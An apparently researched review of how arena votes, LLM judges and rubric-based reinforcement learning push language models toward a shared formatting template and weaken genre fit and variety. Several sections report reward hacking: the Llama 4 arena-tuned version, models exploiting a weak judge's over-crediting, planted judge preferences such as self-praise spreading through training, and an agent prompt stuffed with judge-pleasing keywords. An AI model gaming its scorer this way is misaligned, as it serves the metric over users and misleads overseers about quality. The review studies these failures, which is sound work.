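In April 2025, Meta's attempt to please arena voters became public. When it released its Llama 4 models, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the model that people could download.

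LMArena wrote, in a response reproduced on the software developer Willison's blog (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's matches and changed its policies. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, these matches showed that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one, and used many emoji, which the public one did not. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by AI News, called the model a "chat optimized version we experimented with".

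The experimental version dropped from second to fifth with style control on, The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Length and markdown had evidently helped it, but it kept most of its popularity after the adjustment. Some of what remained may have come from its tone, which the control didn't cover. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the regression to sentiment and emoji.

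The public version of Maverick ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two versions may have differed in content quality as well as style, so style may not explain the whole gap between them. The case still shows that a developer can train a model to win votes, and that voters respond.

### Preferring the template each time

A reader can prefer the template in every comparison and still be worse off when everything uses it. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, a blog post about the Maverick case, compares arena votes to taste tests in which people take one sip each of two colas. They tend to prefer the sweeter one, but that doesn't mean they would rather drink a whole can of it.

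The Compar:IA votes partly fit this comparison. In the formatting regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1 percent when users voted after one exchange, but by only 7.4 percent when they voted after two or more. When the regression also included length and language, the figures were 15.8 and 3.1 percent. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps formatting counts for less once people have seen more of what a model can do. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or read differently, so the longer conversation may not be the cause.

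Sameness across many texts could also harm readers in a way that comparing two answers can't detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the template makes any text 0.2 points more useful, but that as it spreads, readers stop noticing the bold and find it harder to tell one kind of text from another at a glance. Say this makes every text, plain or formatted, less useful by 0.5 points times the template's share of everything people read. Both answers in a comparison lose the same amount, so the templated one always comes out 0.2 points ahead. Once every text uses the template, though, each is 0.3 points less useful than if every text were plain (0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3). None of the studies above measured this harm, so its size is unknown and could be zero.

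## What happens when a model is trained against an LLM judge

Votes and matched pairs show which form people and judges prefer, but not how training on those preferences for hundreds of steps changes a model's writing. Four studies from 2026 examined this using scores from an LLM judge. Three trained the model's weights by reinforcement learning, and the fourth only rewrote a prompt.

### Two judges that came to disagree

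In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, averaging about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, scored each answer by the weighted share of criteria it met. They trained the models with GRPO, using a group of 16 answers to each question.

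Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the model on questions it had not trained on: 1,000 medical prompts from HealthBench-Hard, with rubrics written by physicians, and 368 research questions from ResearchQA. Two judges graded the answers. GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger, costs 20 times as much and comes from another developer, gave the gold score.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. On the medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science task, the gold score peaked at 67.5 percent near step 200 and had fallen about 22 points by step 600. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

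A judge that always scores too high by the same amount can't make one curve fall while the other rises. But the gold judge could have its own bias about style. If Claude marked down long lists, its scores would fall as lists became more common, even if the answers were just as useful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule this out, and point to the answers themselves. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran until it hit the length limit. It is hard to see how a reader could prefer them. Yang and colleagues describe this pattern but give no counts of headers or lists.

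The cheap judge also erred almost entirely by accepting criteria that Claude rejected. At step 600, it marked 89.5 percent of the science criteria as met, and Claude confirmed only about half of those. The reverse mistake never affected more than 3.1 percent of criteria in either subject.

### Why one trick works on every prompt

Many criteria, such as "well-organized" or "uses clear language", recur across rubrics. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on a question about elbows and on a question about dice. Training therefore reinforces the summary on every prompt. A specific criterion, such as stating the age at which an injury is most common, rewards a fact that helps on only one prompt.

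GRPO can make one criterion in 30 decisive because it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers open with a summary, the judge marks only those 4 as well organised, and all 16 tie on everything else. The criterion's weight cancels out, so the answers with a summary get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the criterion accounts for a thirtieth of the score or all of it. This probably happens more often late in training. On the medical task, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 98 percent of the available training score between steps 400 and 600, so few criteria were left to separate its answers.

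Some of the rubrics explicitly required the template. For a question about rolling one die, the rubric required "at least four clearly numbered sections with descriptive headings". For a question about the usual age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury, it required a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of anatomical factors, as well as a brief, direct statement of the age range. A judge that applied these criteria perfectly would still reward headings in answers that need one sentence. In these cases the preference comes from the rubric, not the judge, but Yang and colleagues print only two rubrics in full, so it isn't clear how common such requirements are.

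### Dropping criteria at random

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues remove a random fraction f of the criteria from the score at each training step, always keeping at least three. They score all 16 answers to a question on the same reduced rubric, because otherwise an answer could win just by being scored on easier criteria. Testing uses the full rubric. The method requires no extra judging, since the judge already marks every criterion in one call.

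Dropping criteria doesn't remove a style bonus. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a fraction f of the criteria multiplies every answer's average lead over its group by 1 − f, which leaves the direction of training unchanged. It also adds noise, most of all when a lead depends on one criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 10 points and f is 50 percent. If one answer's whole lead comes from one criterion, it becomes either 10 or 0, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. If the other's comes from ten criteria worth a point each, the average is still 5 but the standard deviation is only 1.6. Training should therefore progress more slowly towards a single trick than towards answers that are better in many ways. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

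The table shows the average gold score, in percent, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and task | No dropout | f = 30% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain from dropout was 7 points, for the 8-billion-parameter model on science. Peak scores hardly changed, so dropout mainly reduced the later decline without preventing it. With f at 50 percent, the same model still lost 16.4 points on science after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The training score stayed almost the same, which suggests that dropout did more than slow learning. In medicine, most of the improvement was in content. At step 600, dropout raised the share of criteria about the patient's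 context that Claude marked as met from 31.3 to 44.0 percent, while the share for communication barely changed (35.4 to 35.9).

Dropout also kept the model's writing more varied. Over steps 300 to 600, the entropy of its output on science averaged 0.347 with dropout and 0.295 without it. The difference on medicine was in the same direction but smaller. But entropy, like the other measures of variety, doesn't detect a shared template.

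Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The medical gains are less certain than they look, because nearly every setting was trained only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine with f at 50 percent, whose two runs with dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1. The run without dropout scored 23.2, so the 3-point gain in the table comes from the better run, and the other run did not improve on it. The 2.8-point gain from block dropout comes from a comparison with the worse run. In the other pair of runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.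 The science results are stronger, since dropout helped in all six comparisons and the largest gains were about twice the difference between those two medical runs.

Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the 16 answers differ most. On the medical task, the model trained with it scored 27.0, against 28.2 for ordinary training, and was behind at every matched checkpoint. They suggest that POW3R puts the most pressure on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit. This is consistent with how the variance of the verdicts changes. If a share p of the answers meets a criterion, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at one half, so a trick that is spreading through the answers would get the most weight when half of them use it. But the result comes from a single run of a simplified version of POW3R, and the 1.2-point deficit is well within the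 difference between two runs with the same settings.

### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

If a weak judge causes the problem, a stronger one should fix it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and changing only the judge. The weak judge was again GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent of both. (This is not fully independent of the dropout study, because both teams included researchers from Scale AI and took rubrics from the same collection.)

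At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated how many of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. Model size made little difference, as the share also rose by about 25 points when they trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models on the medical task with the weak judge.

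They also classified more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria. In 36 percent of cases the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, in 35 percent it credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29 percent it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. All three kinds of error probably favour answers that touch on many topics briefly, which is easy to do in a bulleted list, even though none of them is a preference for layout.

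Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric in the prompt. As training taught the model to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the difference shrank. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training score kept rising.

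A strong judge did not prevent every problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a panel of three models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

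This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded additions. About 90 percent of their weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Less than 9 percent went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Medical answers became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't train on a rubric with a different balance.

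The judging without a rubric wasn't neutral either. Its instructions told the panel to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. No human readers compared the two models' answers.

### Planting a preference in the judge

The researchers in those studies had to infer what the judge was rewarding, but Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) chose the preference themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on the score from an ordinary judge plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part structure. They rewarded each feature separately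 on two tasks, medical questions from HealthBench and an instruction-following set called VerInstruct.

The table gives the step at which exploitation began. Wang and colleagues define this as the point when there is both a clear gap between the scores with and without the bonus and a noticeable share of top-scoring answers with the feature.

| Planted preference | Medical questions | Instruction following |
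|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | 68 | none seen |
| Particular words | 91 | 116 |
| Three-part structure | none seen | 301 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 478 |

Models picked up blessing phrases and particular words fastest, and self-praise slowest. Wang and colleagues attribute this order to how often each feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. In medical answers, blessing phrases were about as common in good answers as in poor ones (odds ratio 1.02). In instruction following, self-praise was more common in poor answers (odds ratio 0.53), so rewarding good answers initially discouraged it. The pattern is plausible, but it is based on six runs.

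The blank cells are relevant to the third explanation, training data and prompts. With the same model, judges and bonus, blessing phrases began to spread by step 68 on medical questions but never spread in instruction following. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model produced these phrases too rarely in instruction following for the bonus to have an effect. If so, a scorer's preference can shape a model's writing only when the training prompts already lead the model to produce the preferred form occasionally.

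The three-part structure also spread slowly after it appeared. Its share of top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. With the bonus at 0.5, the share of top-scoring medical answers containing the planted words rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. Even when asked directly, the model produced the structure only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. These figures probably understate how fast an ordinary template would spread, because Wang and colleagues planted a rigid structure and didn't count plain three-item lists, whereas chat models already write headings and bullets easily.

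The study only partly shows whether the features spread across prompts. Wang and colleagues counted them among answers with a total score of at least 0.99. An answer with the bonus needed only 0.49 from the ordinary judge to qualify, while one without it needed nearly full marks, so the method overstates how common each feature was overall. A share of 60 percent suggests that the planted words appeared in answers to many different prompts, but the study gives no breakdown by prompt or kind of text.

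The study does contain a hint that training on one kind of text affects others. It also tested its models on WritingBench, a general writing test, where the original model scored 4.5. After training on medical questions, the model scored 4.1 with no planted preference and 3.3 with the preference for self-praise. The training included no writing tasks, so its effects must have carried over through the shared weights. The scores don't show whether the stories and letters acquired headings or self-praise, or simply became worse.

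### The same effect without changing the model

This kind of exploitation can happen without gradient training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that checked commercial contracts against compliance rules. Another language model repeatedly rewrote the agents' prompt, and the system kept the versions that scored well, without ever changing the agents' weights.

Part of the score came from an LLM judge that compared the agent's explanation of a problem with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much credit for certain keywords. One rewrite of the prompt made the agent start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those words. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

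A single edit gave every explanation the same opening because all the cases shared one prompt. Similarly, a model uses the same weights for every request, though updating them can affect different requests differently.

Wahi's account shows that the effect can happen, but not how large it usually is. It is one engineer's report on a private system, based on single runs, and it gives no case counts for this result. The compliance test sets, where the judge graded explanations, had fewer than 20 cases each, but a single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both 23.1 and 80.0 percent. The two figures must therefore either combine several test sets or cover different numbers of cases.

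### The missing experiment

These studies give good evidence that the scorer shapes what a model writes. When Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge, the rate of wrongly credited criteria changed, and when Wang and colleagues planted a preference, the preferred feature usually spread. The studies give much less evidence about maximisation, because none of them compared a weak KL penalty with a strong one. They also didn't start the same model from different example answers. *Echo Chamber* varied both the penalty and the training data, but only on maths problems.

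They also can't show how far the template spreads from one genre to another. Medical and scientific questions mostly call for explanations, where headings often help. VerInstruct may contain several kinds of text, but Wang and colleagues report only one result for the whole set.

A better experiment would train one model on equal numbers of requests for assembly instructions, news reports, condolence letters and short stories. The judge would grade content and ignore layout, and the researchers would add a bonus of known size for the template. They could then vary the scorer, the objective and the data separately. The table shows the predictions for letters from the formula for the optimum, with a bonus of 0.5. It uses invented starting figures, with the template appearing in 2 percent of letters after fine-tuning on human writing and 30 percent after fine-tuning on chat assistants' answers.

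| Change from the baseline | Bonus | β | Example answers | Letters in the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.5 | human | 2% |
| Scorer | all genres | 0.5 | human | 5% |
| Objective | none | 0.1 | human | 2% |
| Data | none | 0.5 | assistants' | 30% |
| Scorer and objective | all genres | 0.1 | human | 75% |
| Scorer (one genre) and objective | instructions only | 0.1 | human | 2% |

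The fifth run is necessary because the scorer's preference and the strength of optimisation amplify each other. If we changed only one at a time, each would seem almost harmless, but together they put three quarters of the letters into the template.

Results that differed from the formula would be just as informative. If letters began to follow the template in the third run, strong optimisation would be making genres alike even with a fair scorer. If this happened in the last run, shared weights would be enough to spread the template between genres. Repeating a run with 95 explanations in every 100 requests would also test the effect of the mix of prompts.

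At each checkpoint, the researchers would count headings, bullets and summaries in every genre and measure variety among answers to the same prompt. People would have to judge the letters and stories, because another LLM judge might share the preference under test. Each setting would also need several runs, because the two medical dropout runs differed so much, and three runs of each would make 18. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours in total for at least ten training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, so 18 runs on this scale would probably take less than 4,000.

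## Whether fit to genre is lost, or only variety

Comparing finished models with human writers partly substitutes for that experiment. It can help show whether the differences between genres are shrinking or only the differences within each genre.

Losing fit to genre and losing only variety leave different patterns in the data. One score that separates genres is Biber's first dimension, on which letters score high and news reports score low. The table gives invented averages for these two genres and the spread (standard deviation) of the texts within each.

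| Pattern | Letters | News reports | Gap | Spread within each genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 20 | −10 | 30 | 10 |
| Less variety | 20 | −10 | 30 | 4 |
| Smaller genre differences | 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Both | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Every genre shifted alike | 5 | −25 | 30 | 10 |

When a model loses only variety, genres become easier to tell apart because the texts in each genre move closer to that genre's average. Template homogenisation requires the gap between genres to shrink. In the last row, letters have become too informational and so fit their genre worse. This is easy to mistake for template homogenisation, but the letters are still as far from news reports as they were before.

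### Grammar across genres

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested how well 16 models can continue a human text in its own style. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts of many genres from a corpus of contemporary British English, then used Biber's six dimensions to compare its continuations with what the human authors wrote next. Human texts also drift between their first and second halves, so the researchers measured each model's shift relative to that drift.

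Most models shifted in the same directions. Their continuations were more informational and less abstract than the originals. They were also more explicit about what they referred to, whereas the human author relied on the reader knowing the situation. Their scores on the narrative dimension barely changed. Most of this shared shift looks like the case in the last row of the table, and the models still mostly distinguished stories from other texts.

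A comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests that genres aren't converging, because the gap between fiction and informational writing was wider in the instruction-tuned version than in the version that simply completes text. The shift was mainly in fiction, which was already at the opposite end of the scale from informational writing and moved further out. Press and academic texts stayed roughly where they were. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the completion version had also been trained on human feedback.

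Llama 3.1 gives some evidence for the other side. Its base version came closest of all the models to human style. The tuned version failed completely on some texts, whose scores clustered around −30 on the first dimension. If those texts came from several genres, the clustering would be consistent with convergence.

The models did much worse in Czech, where Milička and colleagues used a separate scheme of eight dimensions. Some models differed from the human style on all eight. The best model in Czech was about as far from human writing as the worst models in English. Adding up eight dimensions instead of six would raise the distance by only about 15 percent, so most of the difference must have another cause, probably the smaller amount of Czech in the training data. Fit to genre therefore seems to depend on how much human writing a model was trained on, as well as on any scorer.

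Reinhart and colleagues (2025) used a similar method, with 500-word continuations and 66 of Biber's features. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("smiling at the crowd, she left") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama's base models were again closer to human writing than its tuned ones. A classifier choosing among people and six models as the source of a text was right 66 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 14 percent of the time if the seven sources were equally common, so the models' styles differed from one another as well as from human style.

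Nieth and colleagues object that this kind of test makes the task easier, because the human opening already contains the patterns the model should produce. Their own prompts described the situation, and the model had to work out the appropriate language for a conversation, an academic introduction, a how-to article, a short story or a news report. They found the same overuse of participial clauses and nominalisations in all five registers, except that the Qwen models avoided it in stories.

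Other errors depended on the register. Models used too many split infinitives in academic writing and too many past participle clauses in stories. The Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic and how-to writing. A classifier trained to recognise machine text in all five registers was less accurate than classifiers trained on a single register. Pooling the registers should not have made detection harder if models wrote everything in one machine style.

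Some of the errors narrow the differences between registers. Models used too many ordinary nouns in conversation and too few in academic writing. Human academic prose has more nouns than conversation, so both errors make the two registers more alike. Almost all the models also made academic writing too narrative, and some made stories not narrative enough. Nieth and colleagues compared each register only with its human counterpart, so they don't report how far apart a model's own registers were.

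Variety within registers usually fell too. The models' total variance on the 67 features was below the human level in four registers, although two models matched people in academic writing. In conversation, the models varied more than people did.

### When different kinds of fiction merge

The clearest evidence that differences between kinds of text can shrink comes from fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written by recruited writers in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points between 40 and 90 percent of the way through and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model write the rest. The versions were the base model and the models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

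They measured theme, emotion and style in each continuation. For theme, they computed how far the meaning moved from each sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A story that stays on one subject and then changes it abruptly scores high. For emotion, they used a classifier to label each sentence. For style, they used embeddings trained to ignore content, and compared collections with the maximum mean discrepancy, the same kind of distance that Nieth and colleagues used.

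| Difference between the three kinds of fiction | Human authors | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme (range of averages) | 0.0116 | 0.0037 |
| Sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity (range, in points) | 17.8 | 3.3 |
| Style (largest squared distance) | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The human *New Yorker* stories differed greatly in style from the other two kinds, but this difference almost disappeared in the final model's continuations. The variety within each kind also fell. For *New Yorker* continuations, the variance in style was about six times the human level in the base model, 0.84 times after SFT, and about half after DPO and reinforcement learning. These results match the row of the first table in which both fit to genre and variety are lost.

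The base model was not a good standard, however, because conflict appeared in about 47 percent of its sentences, against 20 percent in the human endings. Training then cut the share to about 7.5 percent. Li and colleagues reject the idea that post-training only removes excess, as a good editor would, because the final model overshot the human level and ended up furthest from the stories that professional editors had chosen.

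The overshoot was much smaller in other model families. About 41 percent of sentences in human *New Yorker* endings showed conflict, surprise or curiosity. The figure was between 55 and 68 percent for the base versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and between 33 and 39 percent for the tuned versions, so tuning brought all three closer to human writing on this measure.

The figures in the table compare human authors with the final model, so they don't show how much of the convergence the base model already had. The *New Yorker* stories date from 1945 to 2019, so some of the difference in human style may be due to period. Li and colleagues didn't have readers compare the continuations, and they make no claim about the continuations' quality.

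These results are compatible with the register studies. The final model's stories moved towards ordinary human fiction, with no sign of a move towards manuals or news reports. A model could keep the broad difference between a story and a report but lose the finer difference between a literary story and an amateur one, which would still be a loss of genre fit for anyone who asked for a literary story.

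### Whether all models write alike

Researchers have also argued about whether different models produce the same text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. When they plotted embeddings of the answers in two dimensions, the answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models returned the same motto, word for word.

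Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that there are two groups. They had an LLM label what time was compared to in each of 2,150 metaphors that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers, a thief in 4.5 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent, so one metaphor dominated and there were many rare ones. When they tested twelve topics on newer models, time was among the least varied.

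Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues use, which is the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts and lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same prompt share a subject and usually a length, even if their ideas have nothing in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that met the same request with different ideas, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold for convergence in this dispute. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some homogeneity remains after the correction.

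Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured form separately from meaning. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended requests, after removing any instructions about format, and applied 25 measures. For each measure they computed

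N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within one model).

The distances between and within models come from answers to the same request, and the random distance comes from answers drawn across all requests and models. N is 1 if answers from two models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as random answers.

N was 0.905 for embedding similarity, 0.341 for BLEU (which counts shared runs of words), 0.242 for the use of headers and 0.101 for the way answers close. Whether the models seem to write alike therefore depends on which features are compared, since they look almost interchangeable by embedding similarity but different in their headers and closings.

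Embeddings are also a poor guide to what readers notice about form, so embedding evidence of collapse reveals little about layout. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated with their ratings of meaning (0.417) but not significantly with their ratings of form (0.140). The form ratings correlated more strongly (0.590) with whether both answers in a pair used lists or neither did.

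Qiu and colleagues' distances also allow a rough check on whether form follows the request. The distance for headers can be read as the share of pairs in which only one answer has them. That share is 50.7 percent for random pairs, 40.4 percent when different models answer the same request, and 8.0 percent when both answers to a request come from one model. The request then accounts for about 20 percent of the variation in headers, since (50.7 − 40.4)/50.7 = 0.20, and the model for another 64 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other features.

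| Feature | Due to the request | Due to the model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Bold or italics | 28% | 50% | 22% |
| Headers | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Closing formula | 7% | 62% | 31% |

If writers chose their form to suit the task, and agreed on what suits it, the first column would dominate, but it does so only for lists. Whether an answer has headers depends much more on which model wrote it than on what the user asked for. However, the middle column also includes how each model responds to particular requests, so a model could be using headers selectively, by criteria that other models don't share. The requests are also ordinary chat prompts without genre labels.

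Models are converging on parts of the template, but they still finish answers in their own ways. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026, and found that the distance between models fell by 39.8 percent for the use of lists and by 22.3 percent for paragraphing, but rose by 169 percent for closings. Over the same period, answers from the same model became more alike on most measures. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models formed distinct stylistic clusters, and that some models varied more than others.

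### What happens when models rewrite human texts

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), now published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied what happens when language models polish texts that people have already written. They used seven datasets but describe the test of variety for only two, 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 arXiv papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. When GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished these texts, the variance of a combined score for writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the dataset and model. The meaning hardly changed, since 87 percent of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with the original.

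They also tracked more than 778,000 stories, local news articles and research abstracts from 2018 onwards. The variance of complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT appeared, though for abstracts it had already been falling. In stories and abstracts, variance tended to fall after months in which a detector attributed more text to AI. News articles showed no significant link of this kind.

All of this evidence concerns variety within a collection. If rewriting halved the variance of both stories and abstracts but left their averages unchanged, the gap between them, measured in standard deviations, would grow by 41 percent. Sourati and colleagues' result is compatible with that widening, but equally with stories and abstracts becoming more alike. The evidence on news has the same limit. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares two generations of models with human news texts and, as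 Qiu and colleagues summarise it, finds fewer distinct words and constructions in the newer, instruction-tuned models.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) is more informative about genre because it reports the direction of the changes. When three models revised human essays, they used 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns, and 31 to 56 percent fewer even when making minimal edits. People revising the same kind of essay typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent.

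Cutting pronouns this way would affect personal genres most. If a letter has 100 pronouns per thousand words and a report has 30, halving both reduces the gap from 70 to 35. Doubling the nominalisations in both would widen any gap between them, so the same habit can make genres more alike on one feature and less alike on another. The study covers only essays, and a model might keep more of the pronouns in a letter.

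### A lost default or a lost ability

A model that puts headings in condolence letters may be unable to write a plain one, or it may write one whenever the user asks. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two problems that can occur independently. Default collapse occurs when a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, and steerability loss occurs when explicit instructions to take another perspective become less effective.

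Their experiments concern cultural values. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a disagreement such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side. Models trained by SFT chose that side on nearly all new, neutrally worded questions after seeing a small part of the data. As training continued, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Weakening the KL penalty in DPO and reinforcement learning had the same effect.

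The ability lasted longer in free writing. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from two options could still argue for it in their own words, though further training eroded this too. When models failed to follow the instruction, they usually also failed to recognise which answer expressed the requested view. When Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise the views, much of the lost ability came back, while the default stayed mostly the same.

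The formula for the optimum shows how the same thing could happen to layout. Suppose the reference model follows an instruction to write a letter in plain paragraphs 99 times in 100, and the scorer gives the template its usual bonus of 0.41 regardless of the instruction. At β = 0.1, the template appears in 37 percent of these letters, and at β = 0.05 in 97 percent. The formula treats the instruction like any other part of the prompt, so only a scorer that penalises disobedience can protect it. If the scorer deducts a full point for disobeying, the template almost vanishes from these letters, even though it may still dominate when the user doesn't specify a layout.

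The studies of writing suggest that models keep some ability to match a style. The benchmark by Milička and colleagues gave models 500 words of human text and asked them to continue in the same style, and some followed the human text very closely. Nieth and colleagues gave models up to three human examples. No model reached the human range, although Llama 8B improved greatly in stories and news. Li and colleagues observed flattening in fiction even when the prompt contained 90 percent of the story.

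Dierking and colleagues trained on a single goal, which is harsher than ordinary post-training, and they tested opinions rather than genres. Their finding about recognition still suggests which kinds of writing a model would lose first. Headings are easier to recognise than the manner of a literary story. If failed recognition is the usual obstacle, a model should lose the ability to match the voice of a particular kind of fiction long before it loses the ability to drop headings on request.

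## Which remedies bring back variety and fit

Attempts to repair a model's writing also test the explanations for what went wrong. If a remedy removes only one suspected cause and the writing recovers, that explanation gains support. Many remedies are less precise. Training on new examples, for instance, may overwrite the template regardless of what caused it.

### Making judges less fond of formatting

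If the template spreads because the judge prefers its style, a judge without that preference should stop the spread. *Judging the Judges* compared a plain prompt with eight ways of making an LLM judge fairer. These included asking twice with the answers in opposite orders, taking a majority vote over several runs, scoring against a five-part rubric, and having the judge reason step by step before deciding.

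Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias the most, but a lot remained. On a scale where +1 means the judge always chooses markdown, Claude Sonnet 4's bias fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Swapping the order of the answers changed the scores by at most 0.06. Combining reasoning, a rubric and both answer orders raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, but its style bias also rose slightly, to 0.73.

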